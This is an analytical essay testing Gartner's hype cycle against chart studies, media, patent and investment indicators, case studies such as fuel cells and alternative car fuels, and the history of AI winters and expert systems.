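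The chance that a technology now at the peak will complete the path depends on how many of the 100 reach the peak. At least 50 must, since 50 fall from it into the trough. If only those 50 do, a technology at the peak has a 40% chance of falling into the trough and then recovering. If 80 do, the chance is 25%, and if all 100 do, it is 20%. The chance of going straight from the peak to wide adoption, which nobody has measured, would have to be added to these figures.

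*The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line* (2025), a post for corporate managers, estimates that 31% of technologies at the peak ever reach mainstream adoption, which is close to the middle of that range. According to the post, those that do take more than seven years on average to get there from the peak, and six or more technologies arrive at the peak each year. The post includes no data or coding rules and may draw on the same charts, so its agreement with the calculation is only mild support. The seven-year average is also probably too low, because it leaves out technologies that are still on their way and will take longer.

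The evidence therefore weighs against the claim that technologies usually recover. By the only published estimate, most technologies in the trough do not recover, and even the more generous figure of 50% would not justify telling an investor that recovery is the normal outcome. A technology at the peak will more likely than not fail to complete the cycle. These odds are a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a technology, and good evidence about its engineering or sales should quickly outweigh them.

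### Renamed, merged and dropped entries

All of these studies depend on recognising the same technology on different charts, which is difficult. According to CIO Wiki, most of the charts are snapshots of where technologies stand relative to each other at one time, not a series that follows each one. Gartner's analysts did not design the charts as a data set, and they can drop, rename or split an entry, or merge it into a broader one, without explaining the change on the chart.

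Technologies that disappear from the emerging technologies chart are the hardest to interpret. A technology may be dropped because it failed, because it succeeded so completely that it is no longer emerging, or because the analysts wanted the space for something newer. It may also still appear on one of Gartner's other hundred or so charts. The 50 or more technologies that Mullany saw only once make up about a quarter of his total, so counting them all as failures rather than successes would lower the overall success rate by around 25 percentage points. A single appearance also cannot show whether a technology moves through the phases in order.

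This also weakens the finding that few technologies travel the whole curve. If Gartner removes technologies from the chart once they have matured, even one that followed the hype cycle perfectly would seldom appear there from start to finish. The only way to correct for this is to find out separately what became of each technology. The Economist presumably did some of this in its calculations, but Mullany's readers showed how easily one person's judgement can go wrong.

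Renamed entries raise a similar problem. Mullany treated brain-computer interfaces and human augmentation as a single entry under two names. He also grouped Internet micropayments with e-cash, cryptocurrency and Bitcoin, though a commenter in *Technology adoption swerve* objected that Bitcoin solves a different problem. If these payment entries are merged, they look like one idea that keeps returning, which Linden and Fenn would call a phoenix, but if they are counted separately, the early ones look like failures and Bitcoin looks like a new technology. Researchers who merge entries more freely will therefore find fewer failures and longer cycles.

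Analysts also move technologies on the chart for their own reasons. When Gartner (2026) released its latest AI chart in October, its analyst Haritha Khandabattu said some technologies had matured, some were accelerating faster than expected, and others were new to the chart or had been "repositioned" on it.

The technologies on the charts aren't a random sample either. Gartner's analysts choose them, and they have good reason to choose what clients are already asking about. Smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope, with no earlier peak on record. One MetaFilter commenter said JavaScript, the programming language that runs in web browsers, became ubiquitous without much hype. Technologies like these are easy to miss, so the charts probably exaggerate how often success begins with a peak. Gartner's analysts also place every technology on the same curve, which should make the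 technologies' progress look more orderly than it was. Even so, few technologies follow the full path, which is evidence against the claim about order. The evidence would be stronger if Gartner kept every technology on the chart to the end.

The sample is also very mixed. The top ten that Kaivo-oja and colleagues compiled includes both quantum computing and idea management, the practice of collecting and sorting suggestions for new products or improvements. Quantum computing needs advances in physics, while idea management mostly needs software and willing staff. A 40% recovery rate across such a list could be far too high for difficult hardware or far too low for simple software, and none of the published studies gives separate rates.

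### Gartner's defence: a guide to decisions

Gartner presents the charts mainly as a decision aid, not as a promise that technologies will survive. It says they can help clients avoid adopting a technology too early, giving up on it too soon, adopting it too late or holding on to it too long. It also advises clients to act according to their appetite for risk. Those who move early should accept that "risky investments don't always pay off", while more cautious ones can wait for others to prove the technology's value.

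The hype cycle can be useful without holding for every technology, so a single failed technology does not refute it. CIO Wiki credits Gartner's 1999 e-business chart with an accurate prediction.

Advice about timing depends on a forecast of whether the technology will recover from the trough, because that determines whether giving up or holding on is the mistake. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to keep a project alive through the trough and will lose all of it if the technology never recovers. At a 40% chance of recovery, success has to be worth $2.5 million for the company to break even, before allowing for the years of waiting. At an 80% chance, it has to be worth only $1.25 million. Two managers who assume these different rates could look at the same dot on the chart and reach opposite decisions, and the chart doesn't include a recovery rate that would show which of them is right.

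## Evidence from news counts, searches, patents and investment

Gartner's analysts draw the curve before they place any technology on it, so their charts are not evidence that technologies follow it. Other researchers have looked for the curve in newspaper archives, web searches, patent files, conference programmes and public budgets. If the hype cycle has the order of events right, publicity for a technology should peak while it has almost no users, and then fall. A second rise in publicity as adoption spreads would support the claimed recovery, although Linden and Fenn left it unclear whether publicity should return.

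Researchers must first decide whose attention to count. Rantanen (2016), in *Hype cycle detection for certain waste management technologies*, explains that Dedehayir and Steinert rejected Gartner's model partly because a single line cannot represent scientists, investors and customers, who may become excited at different times. Early adopters, for instance, tend to read technical publications, while late adopters follow the mainstream press. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, reviewed the research and found that most of it uses patents, news or searches to try to verify that hype cycles exist, and seldom explains how expectations change.

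### Fuel cells: publicity fell but the work went on

Fuel cells generate electricity from hydrogen or natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning the fuel. Around 2000, newspapers in German-speaking Europe predicted that they would heat and power ordinary houses within a few years. Ruef and Markard (2005) counted articles on fuel cells in the national daily papers from 1994 to 2004. Coverage rose sharply from 1997, peaked in 2001, then collapsed and was still declining in 2004.

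They also read the articles to see what the press expected and how soon. The few articles published until 1998 were optimistic but vague. Between 1999 and 2001, the press settled on a definite product, the "power station in the cellar", and expected it to sell very soon. Some manufacturers missed a launch planned for 2001, but reporters did not blame them. From 2002, the press expected market entry no earlier than 2010.

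Engineering explains much of the change. Ruef and Markard quote a 2003 newspaper report that the units lasted about two years, while conventional heating lasted twenty, and cost 20,000 to 50,000 euros per kilowatt of electrical output. The head of one manufacturer, Vaillant, thought they would be competitive at about 1,000 euros per kilowatt, so the price had to fall by a factor of at least 20.

Ruef and Markard used the number of conference days per year to gauge how much development work was going on. The number peaked in 2002, a year after press coverage, then fell only moderately and settled at a high level. Organisers plan conferences up to two years ahead, which may explain the later peak but not the high level afterwards.

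Konrad and Ruef (2007), in *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments*, found that company projects and public funding had also continued, and suggested two reasons. People had lowered their forecasts for the product but still believed in its larger purposes, such as protecting the climate and securing the energy supply. The excitement had also produced research networks, trade associations and funding programmes that continued after it faded. Ruef and Markard reported that almost every German state had its own hydrogen and fuel cell programme by 2005, and that many such programmes had started in 2002 or later, after the peak.

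In the United States, fuel cells had less protection. Leon (2011) recalled that investors became wary and state policymakers turned to other things, while the industry made slow but steady progress. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) offers an explanation that fits both countries, which is that disappointment did the most damage where people had not turned high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) examined how organisations reacted. By Rantanen's account, those that had joined mainly for their image left, while those that considered fuel cells strategically important stayed.

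The fuel-cell studies support the first half of the claimed order, since publicity did peak and crash before there was a market. They provide little evidence about recovery, because the press count stops three years after the peak. They also show that development can continue when publicity falls, though some of it continued because research programmes approved at the height of the excitement keep spending until their terms end. Ruef and Markard asked how long the protection could last, and noted that Sulzer Hexis, one of the pioneers, was about to close. Two years later, Konrad and Ruef listed Hexis as still in business, with four units of a newer model in field tests.

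### Car fuels: attention moved on to the next technology

The German newspaper count covers a single wave, while *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation* (Melton, Axsen and Sperling, 2016) covers several, using *New York Times* articles from 1980 to 2013. The researchers searched a database for articles on alternatives to petrol cars and kept 963 relevant ones out of 9,310. Five coders marked statements about each technology's benefits or drawbacks as positive or negative, and the researchers subtracted the negative from the positive. They defined hype as a period when articles became both more numerous and more favourable. They compared the results with prototypes from the 15 largest carmakers and with research funding from the US Department of Energy.

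Attention shifted from one technology to another. The table lists the periods of hype that Melton and colleagues identified and each technology's later share of US sales of new cars and other light vehicles.

| Technology | Periods of hype | Share of US sales, 2013 | Verdict in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | 1988–1989 | 0.0% | Failure |
| Natural gas | 1989–1993 | 0.5% | Failure |
| Plug-in electric | 1993–1995; from 2008 | 0.5% | Failure, then limited success |
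| Hydrogen | 1999–2008; possibly from 2013 | 0.0% | Failure |
| Hybrid electric | 2003–2010 | 2.9% | Growing |
| Biofuel | 2004–2008 | 12.2% | Mixed |

None of them was near 30%, where Linden and Fenn's plateau begins. Even the biofuel figure overstates adoption, because it counts vehicles that could run on a blend of up to 85% ethanol, and most owners filled them with ordinary petrol. Biofuels supplied only about 5% of the energy used in transport. A researcher could therefore classify biofuel as a modest success or a failure, depending on whether they defined adoption as buying the vehicle or using the fuel.

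Electric cars come closest to Gartner's full curve. In 1990 General Motors showed a prototype, and California required 2% of carmakers' sales in the state to be emission-free by 1998. The *Times* published about one article a year on electric cars in the 1980s and 25 in 1994. Federal funding rose from $17 million to $102 million a year. California relaxed its rule in 1996, General Motors built barely 1,000 of its electric model, and by 1999 the big carmakers had stopped presenting prototypes. Coverage stayed low for about a decade, then climbed from an average of three articles a year in 2000–2005 to 67 in 2011.

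Melton and colleagues called that second rise in article counts a second hype, because plug-in cars still made up only 0.7% of US sales in 2014 and the coverage was turning negative. The counts alone would suggest a recovery. The later wave did lead to wide adoption in at least some markets, including China and much of Europe. Nobody could have established that from the news counts of 2011, which would have looked the same if sales had stalled. Wide adoption also came more than 20 years after California's rule, which is longer than Linden and Fenn allowed even for long-fuse technologies.

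Hydrogen cars fitted the expected order less well. Carmakers showed an average of 15 hydrogen prototypes a year between 1999 and 2003, but press coverage was most favourable later, in 2004–2007. Annual federal funding rose from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007, then fell to less than a third of that by 2013. Unlike in Germany, funding fell after publicity did. But federal funding for biorefineries held steady at around $200 million a year while press attention dropped after the biofuel wave, so a fall in publicity does not reliably predict a fall in funding.

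Companies may have had more reason to promote hydrogen cars than hybrids. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015), which compares the two, argues that firms have a strong incentive to raise expectations when an innovation depends on new infrastructure. Hybrids can use existing petrol stations, but hydrogen cars need a new network of filling stations. If the argument is right, the height of a peak partly reflects how much help a technology needs from others, and a very high peak may be a sign that the technology will take a long time to be widely adopted.

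### Hybrid cars: three indicators, two shapes

Jun (2012), in *A comparative study of hype cycles among actors within the socio-technical system*, studied hybrid cars as a case of successful market entry. The study used web searches to represent consumers, news reports to represent the people who spread information about the cars, and patent applications to represent producers. Searches and news each rose and fell in a bell curve that did not match the market trend, and the two curves were about five quarters apart. Patents followed something closer to an S-curve while the market was growing.

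These are roughly the two components that theorists add together to produce the hype cycle, and Jun concluded that researchers could verify each with its own data. Jun's study supports the two-curve theory better than Campani and Vaglio's work on OLEDs does, because Jun measured public interest directly instead of using scientific papers. But Jun studied only one product, chosen because it had succeeded, and it had won only a small share of the American market.

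The result also weakens a common use of the hype cycle, because attention can fall after success as well as after disappointment, as Fosdick noticed with DB2. People may have stopped looking up hybrids because the cars had become familiar. An investor who watched only searches or news might have concluded that hybrids were entering a trough and advised against them.

### How often the shape appears

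Researchers who study one famous boom are likely to find a peak, because the boom made the technology famous. In his master's thesis, Rantanen avoided some of this bias by starting from a list of 16 waste-management technologies and related concepts, many of them obscure. He counted news articles about each in the United States, Germany and Brazil, from the earliest available to March 2015.

The Brazilian archive held too few articles to show any trend. Coverage of two technologies in the United States strongly resembled the hype cycle, as did coverage of two others in Germany. That is 4 of 32 national histories, or one in eight, and no technology strongly matched the curve in both countries. Three more seemed to be approaching a peak. Since coverage of most of the technologies had risen only after 2000, coverage of some may have crashed later, so the share that eventually fit is probably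 higher than one in eight. But if the curve described something inherent in a technology, a technology that followed it in Germany should usually have followed it in the United States too.

*Expectations and beliefs in science communication* compares British, Danish and German texts on gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes. Commentators have often described the field as oversold in the early 1990s, but over-optimism was stronger in some of these countries than in others.

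Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared gene therapy, Internet telephony and high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance and need less cooling than earlier superconductors. They concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot" and traced the differences to the level of people's expectations, such as whether they concerned one project or a whole field. In Rantanen's summary, the failure of one project should matter less than a loss of faith in the whole field. A field can also redirect its efforts after disappointment more easily than a company can rescue a product that customers have tried and disliked. These findings bear mainly on the order and timing of the hype cycle's stages. If the height of the peak and the depth of the trough vary with the kind of expectation, a standard curve is a poor guide to what comes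 next.

A broader count gives the model more support. *Patterns of expectations for emerging sustainable technologies* draws on more than 5,000 public statements and other events that expressed expectations about biofuels, hydrogen and natural gas as transport fuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. Rantanen reports that all three showed some features of a hype cycle. Positive expectations rose, and then they fell or negative ones increased. Nine years is too short to show whether expectations for any of the fuels recovered.

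The best evidence for the claimed recovery comes from patents. *Double-boom cycles and the comeback of science-push and market-pull* (2007) reports that science-based technologies typically have two booms, the first set off by scientific advances and the second driven by market demand. This conflicts with theories in which patents rise once and level off. However, it does not show that a second boom is likely for any given field, because identifying one requires decades of patents, which fields abandoned early do not provide.

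This research agrees with the chart studies that few technologies complete Gartner's curve. Rantanen's one in eight is close to The Economist's "maybe a fifth", although he compared the shapes of news counts and the magazine also required wide adoption. On Gartner's charts, suppliers fail or merge during the trough, but German fuel-cell developers carried on through theirs. Attention does not always come before adoption, either. Rantanen cites work by Paananen and Mäkinen, who found that media attention and adoption were highly correlated for some renewable energy sources in Britain and Germany. If the two rise together, there is no early peak of the kind Gartner describes.

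### What the indicators measure

Each of these records stands in for something nobody measured directly, such as what people believed or how well a technology worked. Similar counts for generative AI and quantum computing have the same problems.

Article counts measure how much reporters write, not what people expect. Ruef and Markard warned that a fall in coverage might reflect the press's short attention span for any subject, so they read the articles as well as counting them. Unrelated events can also cause a spike. Rantanen mentions a study of genetically modified mice that set off a wave of worry in the French media about genetic doping in sport, although nobody had caught an athlete doing it. Coverage can also stay high for years without much adoption. CleanTechnica's *Hydrogen Gets Far More Attention Than Its Deployment Justifies* (August 2026) argued that hydrogen received about as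 much attention as electrification despite far less physical deployment.

A scandal and a breakthrough can produce equally many articles, so coding their tone helps to separate enthusiasm from criticism. But tone is a matter of judgement. Melton and colleagues' coders agreed on 86 to 92% of their decisions. Corrected for chance agreement, their scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. By the usual standard, that is only fair to moderate. It is probably good enough to identify a large swing over several years, but not to date a turning point precisely.

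Keywords can create a trough that never happened. Rantanen describes four ways, which Nelson and colleagues identified, in which a count of a term can depart from actual use:

- Early on, people may use a technology before it has an agreed name.
- Companies may avoid a name that has acquired a bad reputation.
- Organisations may adopt the name without doing the work.
- Once a technology is ordinary, writers stop mentioning it.

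Counts of a technology's name exaggerate the peak when people claim to use the technology but don't. They exaggerate the trough when people use it but avoid the name, and they hide the plateau because people seldom mention ordinary things. A researcher could therefore find a boom and a collapse in mentions of the name while use of the technology grew steadily.

Search data reflect public interest more directly than news counts do, but they are relative. Google Trends, a common source, scales each series so that its peak is 100. A technology that millions of people look up can therefore produce the same curve as one that a few thousand look up. The data also don't show why people searched. They may want to buy the product, write an essay about it or find out why one caught fire.

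Patents show that an inventor or company thought an idea worth paying to protect. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the first filing, so a fall in filings shows up late in the record. A rise in filings does not always mean that the technology is improving. Shi and Herniman report Dedehayir and Steinert's suggestion that companies may file a burst of patents because of competitive pressure or a forecast of great promise. In that case patents measure hype, although many studies use them to measure maturity. Patent data can also be incomplete. Rantanen cites research on recombinant DNA, a basic technique of genetic engineering, in which a count of direct patent citations missed almost 90% of the organisations developing or using it.

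Investment is harder to dismiss as talk because investors risk money, but venture funding rises and falls for reasons unrelated to any one technology. When interest rates are low, safe bonds pay little and investors put more into risky funds. Issues in Science and Technology's *What's Behind Technological Hype?* notes that American venture investment grew about sixfold after 2001 and that the 2018 total exceeded the dotcom peak of 2000. If a technology attracted a constant 1% of that money, its funding would have grown sixfold without it becoming more popular with investors. A technology's share of all venture funding is therefore a better measure of enthusiasm than the dollar amount. Even a rising share does not show that the technology works. The same article calls venture capital, patents, scientific papers and share prices "poor indicators of innovativeness", partly because start-ups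 were making record losses while investment in them boomed.

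## Historical evidence: the AI winters and what ended them

Most of the news counts stop within a few years of a peak, too early to show whether the technology recovered. AI has a longer record. Researchers founded the field in 1956, and by 2011 it had come through at least one "AI winter", a period of several years in which funding and interest fell sharply. Many accounts count two winters.

Gartner drew its curve in 1995, after most of these events, so a good fit with them is partly hindsight. Fosdick had already used the rise and fall of expert systems as an example in 1992. Only events after 1995 can test the model as a forecast.

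### Early promises and military money

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". The historian Thomas Haigh quotes the forecast in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). Simon had some reason for confidence. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) recounts that he and Allen Newell had written a program that proved 38 of the 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on logic. One of the program's proofs was shorter than the book's.

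Most funding for early AI research came from the US military. In the 1960s the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of ARPA's money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or fixed deliverables. Because AI research had produced almost nothing that could be sold, a few officials could decide whether the leading laboratories prospered.

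### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into English. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation then paid for about a decade of research on machine translation. In 1964 they set up a committee, ALPAC, to assess what the research had achieved.

ALPAC (1966) concluded that nobody had yet produced a useful machine translation of general scientific text without human help. In a test it cited, people who read physics documents in raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the output by hand used up the time the machine had saved. Hutchins (1996) notes in *ALPAC* that the Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors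 took at least 65. There was also no shortage of translators. One government office had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

In a 1964 paper that ALPAC quoted, Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, wrote that progress had stalled because programs had reached a "semantic barrier", since a good translation depends on what the text means. He told the committee that automatic translation would become practical one day, but that it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the necessary knowledge.

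ALPAC also printed recent translations beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and observed that the older ones were easier to read. Hutchins considers this comparison unfair, because the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences while the later systems worked on unprepared text. The same restriction explains why the demonstration had misled people, since success on chosen sentences showed very little about ordinary documents.

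According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. But the decline had started earlier: Georgetown's project had received no money since 1963, and three other universities had stopped by 1964. A group in Texas carried on until 1975. Hutchins also thinks that spending on translation research was nearer $12–13 million than the $20 million ALPAC reported, because part of the total went to computer equipment and unrelated work.

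Machine translation revived in the 1980s with new approaches and the first large operational systems, as Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation*. Late in that decade, IBM had great success with a statistical method that learned from large collections of text. The method didn't require the understanding that Yngve had thought necessary, so researchers could make progress without solving that problem first.

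### Perceptrons and what they could not learn

Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early neural network, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s. Its 400-pixel camera fed signals through 512 weights to eight outputs. During training, the machine adjusted these weights to fit the examples better.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with one layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. The simplest case has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The network answers yes when

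w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and θ is a threshold. Suppose it should answer yes when exactly one input is on. Then:

- With both inputs off it must answer no, so θ ≥ 0.
- With one input on it must answer yes, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ.
- With both on it must answer no, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The second condition makes w₁ + w₂ greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative. This contradicts the third condition, so training cannot succeed.

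Adding layers removes this limit, but researchers then need a way to decide which weights to change after an error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publicised a solution, backpropagation, in 1986. By then mainstream AI researchers had defined their field around symbolic methods, in which programmers write explicit rules of logic. Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that a leading 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences.

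### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council doubted that AI was delivering what its researchers had promised. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, also wanted expensive American computers. The Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion, which took him two months.

Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated July 1972 and published in 1973, approved of work on industrial automation and computer models of the brain. It was much harsher about attempts to join the two through general-purpose robots, and doubted that AI was a coherent field. Lighthill thought the main technical obstacle was the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at every step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. A computer ten times faster can search only one step further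 ahead in the same time.

Lighthill observed that programs worked when their programmers had supplied a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. He meant the observation as a criticism of general methods, but DENDRAL was also an early expert system, and the next boom grew out of work like it.

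Forecasts on both sides were poor. Scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 that human-scale general intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. Lighthill thought that handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach". But in 1996 NCR put neural networks that read handwritten digits into its commercial cheque-reading machines, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

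The report's independence is doubtful. Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025) cites Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) for evidence that the Council strongly signalled to Lighthill what it expected. Haigh goes further, saying the Council wanted grounds to withdraw money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. The laboratory also had little support. One of its senior scientists had left in 1970, others were quarrelling over computer time, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked there, sided with Lighthill.

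Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. An overview published with the online copy of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973) describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. A review in September 1982 led to new funding through the government's Alvey programme.

American funding tightened because Congress worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities, not because it was disappointed with AI. Congress barred ARPA from paying for research without direct military relevance. Haigh dates the law to 1973, while Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* gives 1969.

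ALPAC studied translation, and Lighthill saw some value in theoretical work on neural networks. Toosi and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that both mostly targeted neural networks, and their account wrongly gives the period a single cause.

### Whether the 1970s were a winter

Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives the conventional dates of the major winters as 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Haigh rejects the first. Membership of SIGART, a US-based association of people interested in AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Its parent body, the computing society ACM, grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English books during the 1970s.

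In an interview summarised by TWiT, a podcast network, Haigh traced the idea of a 1970s winter to accounts from the 1990s, especially by people at MIT. The laboratories ARPA favoured had the most to lose when the agency changed its rules, and their members later wrote many of the memoirs.

But membership doesn't measure funding, and many members may have joined while grants were shrinking. Most likely, money became scarce in Britain and at a few elite American laboratories while the field as a whole grew. Gartner's trough requires a loss of interest, and these figures show little sign of one. The claim that AI "always comes back" therefore rests on one well-documented recovery, and on a second only if the 1970s count as a winter.

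### Expert systems: rules and their upkeep

An expert system consists of if-then rules about one subject and an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to a case and chains their conclusions together. For example, a rule might specify which cabinet a computer needs if the customer orders a certain disk drive. To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, wrote rules, ran test cases, traced each wrong answer to the rule that caused it, and asked the experts for a correction. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had about 600 rules and did as well as human specialists in tests, according to Toosi and colleagues.

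The commercial case for expert systems came from XCON, also called R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into workable computer configurations. It began with 480 rules and, by Haigh's account, shortened delivery times by months. DEC said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Investors and companies followed, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. New firms sold empty "shells", inference engines that customers could fill with their own rules. Others sold Lisp machines, costly workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

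The rules were expensive to maintain. An expert system could not learn, so people had to revise it when products or procedures changed. It was also brittle, meaning its answers became unreliable at the edge of what its rules covered. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost less than $12 million a year, so DEC saved far more than it spent on them if its savings figure was right. Few other companies had a problem as valuable to solve, and many found that they had to hire new experts for systems meant to replace experts.

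Senator adds that expert systems often automated only a small part of someone's job. Diagnosis, for instance, takes up little of a doctor's day, so automating it didn't save much time. Expert-system shells also sold badly, because the main expense was collecting the knowledge that went into them. None of the four best-known expert-system companies exists today.

Relational databases also began as a bold idea of disputed practicality. Impressive prototypes followed, with the crucial work done at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, and start-ups with university connections brought the technology to market. Early on, the two technologies would have looked much alike on a hype cycle. The difference was that ordinary companies could keep a database running. Relational databases became standard equipment in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies.

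### Government programmes and the collapse from 1987

In the early 1980s, Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Toosi and colleagues put its cost at more than $1.3 billion. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind many of the first expert systems, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing. Britain and Europe started their own programmes.

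In 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative. DARPA promised an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and self-driving vehicles for the Army. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that the program's founders knew earlier AI projects had failed, but expected many processors working in parallel to provide the speed those projects had lacked.

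Some researchers warned of the bust before it came. At a 1984 conference panel, published as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described a "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than a few years. In his worst case, which he thought unlikely, within five years DARPA's vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, the start-ups would close and researchers would rename their projects to keep their grants. He called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

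Much of it happened when he had predicted. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, because general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had become good enough and sold in far larger numbers. At the end of that year, DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle and moved its computing money towards numerical supercomputers. Budget cuts under President Reagan contributed. Haigh quotes Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), which says DARPA's leaders swept it "under the carpet". Japan's project quietly lost its original aims in the 1990s.

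McDermott's warning came about two years before attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986. He based the warning, which predated the hype cycle, on what the programmes had promised and what the techniques could do.

Attendance fell until about 1999. The decline may have been mainly American and British. Haigh cites research showing that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

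### Software agents and the semantic web

A smaller wave of enthusiasm, for software agents, began in the middle of this winter. These programs were meant to search the growing World Wide Web, compare offers and do business for their owners. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote the computer scientist Hyacinth Nwana, who warned in 1996 that an information business that ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". By 1999 Nwana and a co-author had conceded that expectations were too high.

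The semantic web, a proposal that gained momentum in 2001, was meant to add labels to web pages that programs could interpret, so that an agent could, for example, tell a price from a telephone number. Research on it boomed between 2000 and 2010 and then faded.

Histories of AI mostly leave out the boom in agents and the semantic web. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen compared 16 published illustrations of AI's ups and downs, and all of them showed 1995–2010 as a winter, with no mention of either boom. One reason is that the ACM's standard list of computing subjects puts the semantic web under information systems rather than AI. The illustrations are weaker evidence than 16 independent charts would be, because Toosi and colleagues adapted theirs from another in the set. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also rescaled every chart to run from +10 to −10, so even a mild dip could score as the deepest possible winter.

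### What came back

AI recovered as a field. Conference attendance returned to its old level in the early 2010s, and by then speech recognition and machine translation worked far better than Lighthill had thought likely. Expert systems, the technique that had attracted the money, did not regain their standing.

The recovery came from methods that had been largely neglected during the 1980s boom. IBM's speech group trained statistical models on text, including 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. In 1984 its system could recognise a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech using nearly the same idea, because processors and storage had become much cheaper. Neural networks also needed fast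 computers and a lot of data, and they remained marginal until the 2010s. Strategic Computing's founders were right that hardware would be important, but it helped most with techniques they had not backed.

People define a field by its goal, so any method that reaches the goal counts as a recovery for the field. AI could fail for good only if everyone stopped trying. But a technique can lose permanently to a rival, and investors mostly invest in techniques. Someone who held shares in an expert-system company through the AI winter owned no part of the neural networks that came later.

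Expert systems survived, however. Database vendors built rule processing into their products, and software companies sold the same idea in the 1990s as "business logic". Linden and Fenn would call this an embedded technology. As with mesh networks in electricity meters, people kept using it, but the excitement did not return.

Neural networks are the exception to the pattern. They excited people around 1960, fell out of favour and eventually returned, though with more layers and a new training method.

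In 2003 Linden and Fenn classed AI as a phoenix, a technology that goes through repeated booms and disappointments, and wrote that it seemed to be "perpetually emerging". They also thought that expert systems and other AI techniques of the 1980s might re-emerge from their niches, but did not include neural networks among their examples. This classification correctly implied another boom, but not its date or the technique that would cause it.

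### Scoring the four claims

The result depends on whether one scores AI as a whole or the techniques within it.

| What is scored | Height of interest | Setback | Position around 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1950s to early 1960s | ALPAC report, 1966 | Revived since the 1980s with other methods |
| Neural networks | Around 1960 | Minsky and Papert's critique, 1969 | Reading cheques since 1996, otherwise marginal |
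| Expert systems | Mid to late 1980s | Collapse from 1987 | Absorbed into databases and business software |
| Software agents | Mid-1990s | Retreat by 1999 | Original vision unfulfilled |
| AI as a whole | 1986, by conference attendance | Low around 1999 | Attendance at or near its old level |

The historical record only partly matches the order of stages in the hype cycle. Expert systems had a recognisable peak, followed by failures and mergers among suppliers. But DEC was already saving money with XCON while excitement was still growing, a stage when, according to Gartner's model, a technology has almost no users. AI as a whole rose and fell more than once, which fits the phoenix category but not the standard curve. Software agents, the only wave that peaked after Gartner published its curve, followed the first half of it.

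The recovery that the hype cycle predicts occurred for AI as a field and for machine translation as a goal. Among individual techniques, neural networks recovered, while expert systems survived mainly inside other products. Four techniques are too few to estimate a recovery rate, and they were not independent, since they shared sponsors and competed for the same researchers.

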